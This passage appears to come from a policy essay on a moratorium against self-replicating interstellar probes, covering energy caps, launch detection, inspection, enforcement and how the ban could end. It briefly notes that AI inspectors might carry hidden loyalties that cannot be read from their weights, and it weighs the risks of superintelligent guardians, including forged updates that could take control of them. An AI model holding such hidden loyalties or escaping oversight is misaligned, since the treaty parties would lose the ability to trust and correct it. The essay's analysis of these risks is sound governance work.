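| Doubling time | Time to reach one-eighth | Time left before exhaustion |
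|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 400 years | 60 years |
| 1 year | 20 years | 3 years |
| 1 month | 20 months | 3 months |

A limit of one eighth therefore gives enough warning at ordinary growth rates but far too little in an industrial explosion. If governments need W years to respond and use doubles every d years, the limit can be at most 2^(−W/d) of the total. Five years of warning requires a limit of 1/32 if use doubles every year, and about 1/1,000 if it doubles every six months.

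A cap on mass is also the wrong limit for this purpose, because one company could surround the Sun and monopolise its light while staying well under the cap. Mercury, which supplies the whole swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, has less than 3 per cent of the mass of the rocky planets, and the proposal does not count the Sun's own material. A cap for all humanity does not determine who gets the permitted eighth either, so it could encourage a race to use it up.

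Elvis and Milligan mainly wanted to preserve wilderness, and they intended the rule to be flexible. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* gives the example of a large population on Mars that needs more than an eighth of the planet's surface and accepts stronger protection for the asteroid belt in exchange. Trades like that make sense for conservation. A limit meant to stop a race should be harder to renegotiate, because the company closest to the limit will have the most to offer in a trade.

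### Six missions under a sample clause

A workable clause could combine the tests, with destination and capability defining the ban and energy limiting industry nearer home:

1. No craft may escape the Sun's gravity if it can build copies of itself at its destination, or could do so with designs or parts sent later, unless the parties agree. Other craft may leave after notice and inspection.
2. Inside the Solar System, an automated industry that can copy itself needs the parties' approval before it starts.
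3. An owner, counted together with every company it controls, must report once it generates 200 gigawatts of solar power off Earth, and needs approval to generate more than 20 terawatts.
4. Nobody gains a right to anything beyond the Solar System by reaching it, using it or announcing a claim.

The two energy figures equal 1 per cent and 100 per cent of what humanity uses today. They are round numbers for illustration, and negotiators might prefer others.

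| Mission | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager-type probe | Allowed after inspection | It leaves but can build nothing |
| Gram-scale camera that a laser pushes past Alpha Centauri | Allowed after inspection | It cannot stop or build |
| 30-gram replicator for Alpha Centauri, registered as a research station | Forbidden without agreement | It can build copies, whatever its stated purpose |
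| Starmind | Allowed | It cannot copy itself and generates less than 200 gigawatts |
| Lunar factory that makes satellite parts but imports its computer chips | Allowed | It cannot copy itself without shipments from Earth |
| Self-copying asteroid factory | Needs approval before it starts | It could grow into a Dyson swarm |

The laser in the second mission is more worrying than the camera, because its owner could use it to send a replicator next. Engineers have proposed lasers of around 100 gigawatts for such flights, which is less than Starmind's total power. The clause would therefore have to cover each launch, since the second craft could differ from the one that was approved.

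The lunar factory could change category without any new construction large enough to see, if its owner learned to make chips on the Moon. Until then, imports limit its growth. If chips and other imports are 1 per cent of its mass, a billion-tonne factory needs 10 million tonnes of shipments, which governments on Earth could stop. A mining company that only wanted to sell metal could likewise avoid the approval rule by relying on Earth for some essential part.

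The asteroid factory needs approval in advance because the energy thresholds would take effect too late. If it started with one megawatt of solar panels and doubled every month, it would reach 200 gigawatts after about 18 months and 20 terawatts less than seven months later. After five years it would be collecting more than a thousandth of the Sun's output.

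## Detecting and stopping a launch

Governments could stop an illegal launch while the probe, its launcher or its factory was still within reach, but they would probably never catch a fast probe once it had left. To enforce a moratorium, they would have to notice the preparations in time and give somebody the power to act, without making it easier for that enforcer to launch first.

### Chasing a probe that has left

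Suppose a probe leaves at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and a year later other governments send a pursuer at 99 per cent. Sandberg's overtaking formula gives the distance at which the pursuer draws level:

L = 1 / (1/0.9 − 1/0.99) = 9.9 light-years.

The pursuer takes ten years to get that far. By then the probe could have stopped at Sirius or at several nearer stars. If it was heading for the nearest star, it arrived about seven months before the pursuer could. The next table covers other probe speeds, with the pursuer always at 99 per cent of light speed.

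| Probe's speed (share of light speed) | Where a pursuer leaving a year later draws level | Longest delay that still gets the pursuer to the nearest star first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 light-years | 38 years |
| 20% | 0.25 light-years | 17 years |
| 50% | 1 light-year | 4 years |
| 90% | 9.9 light-years | 5 months |
| 98% | 97 light-years | 16 days |

The pursuer would also have to find the probe. If its senders misjudged the direction of departure by one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree), the pursuer would be off course by about three times the distance between the Earth and the Sun after 9.9 light-years. It would approach the probe at about 83 per cent of light speed, which leaves little time to search, so without accurate tracking all the way, a hit would take extraordinary luck. A hit would destroy the probe, since one gram striking at that speed carries as much energy as 17 kilotons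 of TNT.

A radio warning travels faster than any pursuer, but it helps only if it arrives before the probe and someone at the destination can act on it. A message sent a year after the probe in the example would not overtake it until nine light-years out. To warn a guard at the nearest star in time, governments would have to notice the launch within about six months.

Guards would therefore have to be in place before anyone broke the ban. At the star density in Sandberg's model, about 17,000 stars lie within 100 light-years, and a violator could choose any of them or travel beyond them all. Each guard would have to maintain itself for centuries, and it might need its own industry to stop a growing one. A guard with its own industry would be a settling probe, like the police probes that Armstrong and Sandberg imagine, and would also need controls.

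Slow probes leave more time to respond. If one set out for the nearest star at 10 per cent of light speed, governments would have decades to send something faster and have it waiting there. They would still have to know that the probe had left and where it was going.

### What a launch would reveal

A one-kilogram probe at 99 per cent of light speed carries as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. A one-gigawatt beam, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would take over 17 years to supply that energy, even at perfect efficiency.

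Slower and lighter probes need far less, though not as little as their energy of motion suggests. Light that bounces off a slow sail keeps most of its energy, so most of the beam goes to waste. To bring a perfect mirror of mass m to speed v, a beam has to supply

E = ½(γ − 1 + γv/c)mc²,

where γ is the same factor as before. The table applies this to a one-kilogram craft.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy of motion, as TNT | Time for a 1-gigawatt beam at perfect efficiency | Time for the same beam pushing a perfect mirror |
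|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 kiloton | 75 minutes | 5 days |
| 10% | 108 kilotons | 5 days | 55 days |
| 50% | 3.3 megatons | 5 months | 1 year |
| 90% | 28 megatons | 3.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 131 megatons | 17 years | 19 years |

These figures leave out the brakes, which a probe needs if it is to settle rather than just photograph a star as it flies past. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator needs a 15-tonne fusion rocket to stop from 80 per cent of light speed. Accelerating that rocket to that speed would take about 240 years of the entire 120-gigawatt output planned for SpaceX's Starmind constellation. With antimatter brakes, the craft would weigh five kilograms, and the same power could bring it to 99 per cent of light speed in about nine months. But making the antimatter first would require a large industry of its own.

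Many governments and some companies could afford to launch a small craft to another star. Breakthrough Starshot aims to send gram-scale craft past Alpha Centauri at 20 per cent of light speed. *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (2018) puts the cost of the ground-based launcher at $8 billion, if lasers become very cheap, and the energy for each sail at $6 million. A launcher for 1 per cent of light speed would cost $517 million. Parkin (2022), in *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails*, describes a $610 million laser that could launch a ten-kilogram craft at 0.1 per cent of light speed, though the craft would take more than 4,000 years to reach the nearest star. For enforcement, the low cost of each launch matters more than the cost of the launcher, because inspectors would have to watch a launcher for as long as it existed.

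A powerful beam is hard to see from the side. Benford and Benford (2016), in *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable*, surveyed designs for beam-driven spacecraft to find which ones astronomers could detect around other stars. A typical beam for a starship at 10 per cent of light speed would carry a terawatt but be only about three kilometres wide after travelling the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They conclude that observers would see such a beam only from inside it. Even the destination star would usually be outside the beam, because the launcher aims at where the star will be when the ship arrives.

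When a laser pushes a light sail, some of the light misses the sail and could be detected far away. In *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails with the Roman, Rubin and Euclid Observatories*, Guillochon and Loeb (2026) calculated how much would miss when pushing a one-tonne craft between planets. Accelerating the craft at one g (the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface) takes 1.5 terawatts from a laser array 10 to 40 kilometres wide, and about 5 per cent of the beam misses. NASA's Roman telescope, launched in August 2026, could detect the flash from the far side of the galaxy, but only from within a strip that covers about a trillionth of the sky. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that a beam matched perfectly to its sail would leak nothing, and that engineers will try to get close to that.

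These studies concern launchers in other star systems. A sensor in the Solar System could be more than a billion times closer than the launchers Guillochon and Loeb consider, so it might pick up much fainter stray light. Governments watching the Solar System could also look for the launcher itself. If the lasers in Guillochon and Loeb's array turned half their power into light, the array would also give off 1.5 terawatts of heat. Governments would probably notice such an array, and they would have years to notice someone building it.

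Small launchers would be harder to identify. Guillochon and Loeb calculate that ten gigawatts could accelerate a seven-kilogram craft at one g, and they compare this with Stargate, a ten-gigawatt American data-centre programme. High power use alone therefore no longer shows that someone is building a launcher.

Rockets produce different signs. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) suggests that the exhaust of a heavy starship might be visible, depending on its size and distance, and that an engine driven by fusion explosions could give off flashes of X-rays. The exhaust of a ship travelling close to light speed would look brighter than it is if the ship were approaching the observer, and dimmer if it were departing.

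A probe would be much harder to see once it had finished accelerating. Hoang and Loeb (2020), in *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects*, calculated how brightly a fast object would glow as sunlight and gas heated it. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the James Webb telescope could detect an object larger than about 50 centimetres. At 100 times that distance, it would have to be at least 100 metres across according to their abstract, or about 400 metres according to their main text. A probe at 90 per cent of light speed would get that far in about 15 hours.

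Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume an exposure of nearly three hours. A fast object would leave the telescope's field of view in that time unless the telescope followed it. Hoang and Loeb add that most sky surveys discard objects that move too quickly. Even in Earth orbit, current systems cannot track anything smaller than about five to ten centimetres, according to Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a study by Fin Moorhouse. It is therefore unrealistic to expect to track a 30-gram replicator between the stars.

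### What inspectors would check

Registration is the easiest measure, because governments already do it. Under a UN convention in force since 1976, they report the objects they launch, with the orbit and general function of each. But they may report after the launch, which would be too late to stop a craft. A moratorium would need them to register each craft well before departure, including its mass, destination and manufacturing equipment. The register would not reveal an undeclared craft, but launching one would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what the craft could do.

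Inspectors would then compare the craft with its entry. Moorhouse notes that launch companies already examine most payloads carefully, mainly to avoid expensive failures. He still guesses that it would be too easy to hide a destructive device in a payload, and suggests international inspections modeled on those for nuclear material. His main concern is somebody launching a huge mass of debris, which inspectors could hardly overlook, but a replicator weighing 30 grams would be much harder to find.

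Inspectors would have to examine every craft able to leave Earth orbit, because someone who wants to settle the galaxy needs to get only one probe through. If a government hid 100 forbidden missiles, inspectors who checked a random tenth of all its missiles would almost certainly find at least one, but the same sampling rate would miss a single probe nine times out of ten. Inspecting every craft is feasible today, when about 3,000 objects a year go into space, but traffic is growing quickly. If SpaceX launches its Starmind satellites only as fast as its licence requires, it will have to put up about 500 a day between 2035 and 2040.

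Inspections at launch sites on Earth would also miss any craft that machines built on the Moon or an asteroid, so inspectors would need access to factories and power plants in space. The sample clause's reporting threshold of 200 gigawatts is meant to detect a growing Dyson swarm. It is much too high for detecting launches, because that much power could bring a one-kilogram probe to 99 per cent of light speed in about a month. Equipment that can focus power on a distant moving target needs a separate, lower threshold, perhaps one gigawatt.

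Inspectors with infrared telescopes could check such sites from a distance by comparing the sunlight each site collects with the heat it gives off. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, whereas a launcher sends much of its energy away in a beam. The method would work only for large launchers, because a one-gigawatt beam is less than 1 per cent of Starmind's planned output. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware in person to find a small one.

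Governments would also need sensors that they all trust, or each accusation would depend on one country's secret evidence. Part of such a network already exists. The Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year sky survey in June 2026, and astronomers could agree to keep records of very fast objects instead of discarding them. Telescopes near the Earth cannot see past the Sun, so full coverage would need others elsewhere in the Solar System.

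Secrecy will be the main objection to inspections, because the factories that governments most need to inspect will contain their owners' most valuable designs. An AI inspector could examine everything at a site and report only whether it had found a violation. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international specialists worked on simpler devices for arms control, which would measure a sealed container of weapons material and show only a green or red light. The hard part was convincing the owner that the device leaked nothing and convincing the inspectors that the owner had not tampered with it.

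An AI inspector would have the same problem, but worse, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden loyalty. Rival governments could each supply an AI inspector to examine the same site, and any one of these could call in human inspectors. If three inspectors each checked the same 180,000 craft a year and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, people would have to investigate about 54 false alarms a year. That is manageable if an alarm leads only to a closer look and not to an automatic attack.

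### What the nuclear test ban can teach

The closest existing model for a shared network is the one that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs to detect nuclear explosions. When complete, it will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the stations and 14 of the laboratories had been certified by the end of 2025. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* records that they detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

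All this costs little by the standards of space projects. The CTBTO had 325 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of $139 million for 2026, less than 2 per cent of the price of Starshot's launcher. Maintenance is a constant problem. Technicians had to work on over 130 stations in 2025, and some equipment is past its useful life. The network did not achieve full underwater coverage until 2026, after the repair announced in CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*. Members paid about 84 per cent of their dues on time in 2025, down from about 95 per cent in 2024. A moratorium that had to last for centuries would need steadier funding.

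The network also shows that monitoring can start before a treaty takes effect. Countries began signing the test ban in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The stations have still been running for decades and send their data to the countries that signed. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. They can only practise, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). A space moratorium would depend on inspections much more, so its drafters should avoid giving each of 44 governments the power to delay them.

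The comparison with nuclear tests fails on timing. A nuclear explosion can be detected around the world, and other governments can still respond a week later. North Korea tested five more bombs after its first, but none of those tests put anything permanently out of its neighbours' reach. A space network that detected every launch a day late might deter some violators, but it would be too late to stop the probes. The network would therefore have to detect construction, which is slower and more ambiguous than an explosion.

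### Closing the sky with debris

Someone might try to enforce a ban physically by filling Earth orbit with debris, so that nothing could get out. Moorhouse studied whether this would work. In his model, the number of fatal collisions to expect on one launch is

E = nσvT,

where n is the density of dangerous fragments, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the relative speed and T is the time spent in the crowded zone. A rocket leaving the Earth crosses that zone in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays in it for years. At present, Moorhouse expects about one fatal collision in every two million launches.

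Debris could increase greatly by accident if collisions produced fragments that caused further collisions. He thinks this is more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep ignoring disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding or removing debris. In a severe case, he expects 0.25 fatal collisions per launch. The table adds a deliberate barrier dense enough to cause ten per launch. It also applies his model to shielding that stops 99 per cent of otherwise fatal hits.

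| Case | Fatal collisions per launch | Chance of getting through | Chance with shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0000005 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Severe accidental build-up | 0.25 | 78% | 99.8% |
| Deliberate barrier | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 90% |

Without shielding, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of getting one rocket through the deliberate barrier. Shielding is so effective because it reduces the expected number of fatal hits, and the chance of success falls exponentially with that number. It doesn't have to be very heavy, because a thin outer sheet breaks a fast fragment into a spray that a second wall can absorb. Moorhouse estimates that, with the outer sheet, an aluminium wall less than a centimetre thick would stop a one-centimetre fragment. Without it, the wall would have to be nearly five centimetres thick. He is unsure how well this would work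 in the worst cases, but thinks that rockets would eventually have the advantage.

Debris is therefore a poor way to enforce a moratorium. It would stop careless launches but not a determined violator with armoured rockets, and it would not stop probes that machines had built on the Moon or an asteroid. It would also destroy satellites that governments use to verify arms control agreements. Moorhouse finds it very implausible that a world unable to check payloads would agree to close off orbit for a while.

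He takes the opposite danger more seriously. A country could send a self-sufficient industry into space and then use debris to trap everyone else on Earth. It would have trouble doing this quickly or secretly, and other countries could attack its launch sites or race to get their own craft out. But even a one-year delay could be decisive if industry in space doubled every month.

Moorhouse's reassuring result about debris does not cover other ways to block launches, such as sabotaging launch sites or shooting down rockets as they climb. He did not study these, and he warns that they could be far more effective. A moratorium should therefore also forbid its members from blocking one another's access to space, except when they act jointly against a launch that breaks the ban.

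### Sanctions and the enforcer

Sanctions work best before a launch, while the violator still needs other people. Governments could withhold computer chips and launch services, cancel licences or take control of the launcher. After a launch they could still punish the people who stayed behind, for instance by seizing a company's assets or cancelling a country's guaranteed share of space. They could also press the probe's sponsors to order it to shut down, which would work only if the probe still accepted commands from home. If the probe travelled at 90 per cent of light speed and the order was sent a year after launch, the order would reach the nearest star about six months after the probe did, when the probe's industry there might still be small.

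How well inspectors have to perform depends on what the violator wants. Suppose they catch an attempt with probability d, getting caught costs the violator S, and success is worth V. The attempt is worth making if

(1 − d)V > dS.

If the value of success (V) equals the penalty (S), catching just over half of all attempts is enough to deter the violator. If success is worth 100 times the penalty, inspectors have to catch more than 99 per cent. Most companies and governments are probably closer to the first case, because they have a lot to lose on Earth and little immediate use for another star. A group that wants as many galaxies as possible is closer to the second, and no penalty imposed on Earth would be large enough to make up for weak inspections.

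Members could also try to deter a slow launch, without any punishment on Earth, by keeping fast probes ready to claim the destination before the violator arrived. If the violator travelled at half the speed of light, these probes could leave up to four years later and still reach the nearest star first. But they would already be capable of settling space, so whoever controlled them could break the ban more easily than anyone else.

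The same difficulty affects any enforcer. The United States dominates launch capacity, so it could stop many launches by refusing to carry the parts. Nobody else could stop an American launch that way. An enforcer might exempt itself out of ambition, or because it believed a rival was about to escape and it had to go first. If it also owned the best sensors, other governments could not check whether the danger was real.

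Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for countries exempting themselves from rules that bind others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and requires its other members to forgo the weapons and accept inspections. The same five can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and the CTBTO lists only two of them, Britain and France, as having ratified the test ban. Other countries have lived with this inequality for more than half a century, partly because they could keep bargaining over it, whereas in space a single exempt launch might end the bargaining.

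Dividing control among rivals would reduce the danger. Suppose five governments each hold a key to the enforcer's equipment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging any request. If all five must agree, they will approve a justified action only 59 per cent of the time. If three are enough, they will approve a justified action 99 per cent of the time and an unjustified one less than 1 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the governments judge independently, so no three of them should be close allies. Five copies of the same AI system would be no better than one, because they would make the same mistakes.

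Other members also need a right to inspect the enforcer without asking its permission. Under the test ban, an inspection will need 30 votes in a council of 51, and a powerful country might be able to block that majority. The Antarctic rule is safer here because it lets any voting member inspect any station. Inspectors should visit the enforcer's lasers first, because a laser powerful enough to disable a distant probe could also launch one.

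## Deciding when the moratorium ends

If a moratorium lasts until governments settle who may claim what, they need to agree on what "settled" means. They could sign an agreement dividing up space within a few years but never be able to enforce it around another star. The rule for ending the moratorium also affects negotiations from the start, because it determines who gains if they fail.

### What has to be settled before a launch

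Governments might consider the matter resolved once they have agreed on shares, agreed on a procedure for allotting shares later, set up a court for disputes, or become able to enforce the whole arrangement at a distance. The table shows which of these they could still achieve after a settling probe has left.

| Meaning of "settled" | Still possible after a launch? |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on the shares | Only for places the probe and its descendants do not hold |
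| Everyone agrees how to allot shares | Yes, but the procedure could not take back what the settlers hold |
| A court can resolve disputes | Yes, but the settlers could ignore it |
| Someone can enforce the agreement at a distance | Probably not, unless the means of enforcement left with the probe |

People can revise shares, procedures and courts on Earth, but enforcement has to travel into space. Forethought advises against sending probes first and guardians later, because settlers might outrun or overpower guardians that arrived late. It also cites Kevin Kohler, who observes that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, roughly the length of the voyage from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A radio message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long.

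If a probe launches without a guardian, the settlers can therefore keep whatever they can defend, regardless of any later share, vote or ruling. 80,000 Hours also warns that if groups settle separately with little governance, getting all of humanity to agree on anything, such as banning a powerful weapon, could become far more difficult. If the probe carries a guardian that obeys later decisions from home, governments can still change the shares by radio. The moratorium could then end before anyone has agreed on final shares, as long as there is a procedure for choosing them and a way to enforce the result.

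### Dates, conditions and votes

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that commitments should be explicitly temporary where nobody yet has the wisdom to decide permanently, and he names the use of space resources as one such case. He quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that most adults who had accepted a law would be dead by then.

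Letting a law expire is usually the cautious choice, because a legislature that regrets it can pass the law again. But if a moratorium lapses for a year and one probe leaves, no later generation can undo the launch. The people alive when a 19-year moratorium expired would be deciding for everyone after them, which is what Jefferson objected to. His principle supports regular reviews but counts against automatic expiry.

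Intelsat, the satellite project that MacAskill offers as a precedent, operated under interim terms until definitive ones replaced them, so the satellites kept working while governments negotiated. Those negotiations began five years after the interim agreements, and the new terms took effect four years later. But this arrangement gave the United States a reason to stall, because it held more than half the votes under the interim terms, through a company called Comsat, and lost that majority under the definitive ones.

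Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) copies this model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its draft treaty requires definitive terms within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever is sooner, but has no fallback if the members miss the deadline. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent, and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. Under these rules, the United States alone or any four founding members together could prevent a moratorium from ending.

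| How the ban ends | If the parties cannot agree | Who gains from stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The ban ends and a race can start | Whoever expects to be ahead on that date |
| Date with renewal | The ban ends | Whoever expects to be ahead and can block renewal |
| Listed conditions | The ban continues while they argue over whether the conditions hold | Anyone who prefers the ban and helps to certify the conditions |
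| Supermajority vote | The ban continues | Any minority large enough to block release |
| Any one party's trigger | Launches may go ahead with incomplete rules | The party that wants to launch |

A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* pointed out that the terms on which countries leave such an arrangement may depend heavily on what each gets if talks fail. In the earlier bargaining example, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race and wants at least 64 per cent of the universe in exchange for not racing. It can insist on that share if the ban ends when talks fail. But if the ban continues, the leader gets nothing beyond the Solar System until it agrees to a deal, so it might accept less. Weaker parties should therefore prefer a ban that continues by default, if the leader would obey it.

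A fixed date also gives everyone time to prepare for the race. A commenter on AI Futures Project's scenario raised the same problem about a plan to freeze AI capabilities while chip factories kept expanding. When the freeze ended, there would be far more chips, and AI would advance much faster than if the factories had not expanded. The commenter preferred to reduce chip production, so that if anyone left the deal, rapid AI progress would take as long as possible to resume and governments would have time to negotiate another deal. Likewise, if launch equipment doubled every year during a 20-year ban, the race would start with about a million times as much of it, so any ban with an end date also needs limits on launch equipment.

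MacAskill also suggests measuring a law's lifetime in computation instead of years. This makes some sense for a ban meant to allow time for thought, since AI systems may do much of the thinking. But suppose a ban lasted until computers had done as much computation as today's computers could do in 20 years. If the stock of hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the ban would end after a little over three years, and whoever owned the most computers could make it end sooner.

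Letting any one party start the countdown has a different weakness, because that party may gain if the others fail to finish the rules in time. The seabed's two-year rule showed this problem. Antarctica's mining ban is safer because a review conference can change it from 2048, but the ban doesn't lapse if the conference fails. A moratorium that ends when listed conditions are met is safe in the same way, but only if someone can tell when they have been met. For example, a ban that lasted until physicists had ruled out every possible disaster would probably never end.

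### A guardian on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published in August 2026, would allow probes to be released only if each carried a superintelligent guardian. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people's rights and defends them from attack. The space supplement to *AI 2040* briefly mentions the idea as a way to enforce property rights.

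The guardian would enforce a short code against seizing other people's resources, causing astronomical suffering or endangering the universe. To do this, it would need enough power to defeat anyone else in the settlement. To keep that power, it would monitor industrial growth and any new superintelligence. It or a trusted delegate would also audit how people used computers and other resources. People in different star systems could ask their guardians to enforce contracts between them. Forethought is less sure whether guardians should collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

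Every probe leaving the new settlement would have to carry its own copy of the guardian, so enforcement would spread as fast as the settlers did. Guardians would also stop launches that broke the rules against racing. Slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves would be exempt. The requirement would start with the first probe that could win a space race or set off a disaster reaching other stars, though Forethought accepts that nobody knows what capabilities that takes. A drafter would have to set the threshold low, because one mistake could release a settler that no guardian ever caught.

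Legitimate authorities could update the code by message. If people voted for a new prohibition, every guardian would adopt it, and if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, guardians everywhere would learn to watch for it. Forethought does not expect such warnings to be needed, because science should be well advanced before settlement begins. An update would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and would never reach settlements that the expansion of space had carried far enough away. The system also creates a security risk, because anyone who could forge an update might control every settlement it reached.

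The guardians could eventually switch themselves off, once settlers had reached every star they could and the galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to affect the others. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But nothing would then prevent a settlement from creating suffering within its own borders.

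The first objection Forethought raises to its own proposal is lock-in. A code that was too broad and too hard to change could stop moral and social progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous groups evade or rewrite it. Forethought replies that the alternatives, such as filling space with a single kind of happy mind or letting a wise AI make every important decision, would fix far more in place. It wants careful reflection before anyone finalises the code.

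Another objection is that identical guardians would share any flaw. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1 per cent chance that every settlement is at risk. With ten independent designs, it is almost impossible that all are flawed, but the chance that at least one is rises to nearly 10 per cent. Ten designs are better if a failure harms only its own settlement, and worse if one rogue settlement can destroy the others. Forethought cites an argument by Damon Binder that there is about a 25 per cent chance that people could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately, so the choice between one design and several may depend on unresolved physics.

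Forethought wants settlements to be reliable enough that the expected number of failures, across all of them and the whole future, is far below one. If there were a guardian at each of the roughly 10²¹ stars within reach, keeping that number to 0.01 would require each guardian to have at most a one in 10²³ chance of ever failing. No test could establish a figure that low, but Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software might do so.

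Surveillance would also have to be fairly extensive. A guardian might need to monitor every large industrial site for superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to disable the guardian itself. Some people would find this incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought favours limiting enforcement to the gravest harms, such as vacuum decay, where even one attempt would be intolerable. Settlers would otherwise govern themselves, and some lesser offences, such as tax evasion, could be tolerated.

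Forethought would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code. It expects such guarantees to be possible eventually, but nobody can give them now. A moratorium that could end only with guardians in place would become permanent if those guarantees proved impossible. It would be better to let the moratorium end once there is some proven means of enforcement, and to let the parties judge what qualifies.

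A reader of Forethought's proposal suggested raising everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what went wrong, and repeating this until people had their full shares of a Dyson swarm. The reader counted about nine steps, which is right if people start with all the sunlight that reaches Earth. It would take 13 steps from humanity's present energy use. Trials inside the Solar System would reveal failures while other people were still close enough to respond, but they could not reproduce a delay of thousands of years.

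### Whose consent counts

A treaty between states may not be enough to end the moratorium. *A night-watchman ASI* argues that nobody today should honour a hypothetical treaty of 1700 that traded parts of Canada for the Milky Way, because the major powers of 1700 did not speak for people now alive and did not understand how much they were giving away. Both reasons also apply to a division of the universe made this century. Under the post's proposal, a consensus of major powers could amend or retire the AI enforcer. The proposal avoids naming the United States or China as those powers because they may not matter in 100 years, and naming them could then look as odd as a treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power would look now.

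Counting states would also give Nauru's 12,000 people the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. Requiring approval from both a large majority of states and states with a large majority of the world's population would prevent small countries from outvoting most of humanity and a few populous ones from deciding alone.

Future people cannot vote, so the best protection for them is to leave the use of most of space undecided. *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024* (Miller, 2024) summarises a talk in which Jonas Vollmer of Polaris Ventures proposed reserving the Solar System for people alive today. Most other accessible space would go to "reflection procedures" that could adapt as human values changed. Present governments would choose those procedures, so the proposal gives them more influence over the future than it might seem to.

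Vollmer also wanted basic rights for sentient AIs. Digital minds may have more at stake than anyone, since small probes could carry software far more easily than living people. But giving each of them a vote would invite abuse, because one mind that doubled its copies every day would outnumber humanity in 33 days. A treaty could protect digital minds from torture and slavery from the start, and postpone deciding whether they could vote until people understood which digital minds were conscious and how to count copies.

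### A ban that nobody can lift

A moratorium could also fail by lasting forever. Each year of delay loses only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, so a 1 per cent chance that nobody ever lifts the ban loses as much, on average, as 50 million years of waiting.

Requiring consensus to end the moratorium would probably prolong it. If each of 190 governments had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting at any review, all of them would agree only 15 per cent of the time. With a review every 20 years, the moratorium would last about 135 years on average, and a single government that always objected could keep it in place indefinitely. The investor Peter Thiel once wrote that outer space offered a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics", and some governments might object because they don't want their subjects to escape.

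Whoever enforces the ban could also use it against rivals. A Forethought podcast from November 2026 discusses whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, using its lead in launches and the space-based interceptors planned for its Golden Dome missile shield. A moratorium might make this easier by giving the strongest power a legal excuse to stop other countries' rockets. That power could then take over the Solar System's industry and keep the ban in place until no rival was left.

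Gradually lowering the majority needed to lift the ban would help guard against both lifting it too early and letting a small group prolong it. The ban would be hardest to lift at first, when governments know little and a hasty decision could do the most damage. The threshold should always stay above a simple majority, because otherwise one bloc might vote to release space on terms that suit only its members.

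### A sample ending clause

A clause along these lines might read:

1. The ban continues until the parties vote for a release. Each release covers at most a tenth of the reachable universe, on the same terms for everyone.
2. A release needs 80 per cent of the parties, representing 80 per cent of their combined population. Both figures fall to 70 per cent after 20 years and to 60 per cent after 40, and then stay there.
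3. The parties must first agree on how to allot what they release, who will resolve disputes and how each probe will enforce the result, including a ban on torturing or enslaving human or digital minds. The vote on release also decides whether these arrangements are good enough.
4. No vote can reduce a party's guaranteed minimum share without its consent.
5. Five governments hold the keys to enforcement, and other governments replace them every ten years.
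6. A violation does not end the ban. The violator loses its vote and its share. If its probe has left, any three key-holders may send probes to limit what it takes, and whatever these reach stays common property until a later release.

Suppose that in year 12, 84 per cent of the parties, with 81 per cent of the population, approve a release. Everyone, including the parties that voted no, can then launch towards the first tenth. The other nine-tenths stay closed, and the guardians or other enforcers on the first probes must keep settlers out. If the enforcers have a flaw that does not spread, the parties can correct it before the next vote.

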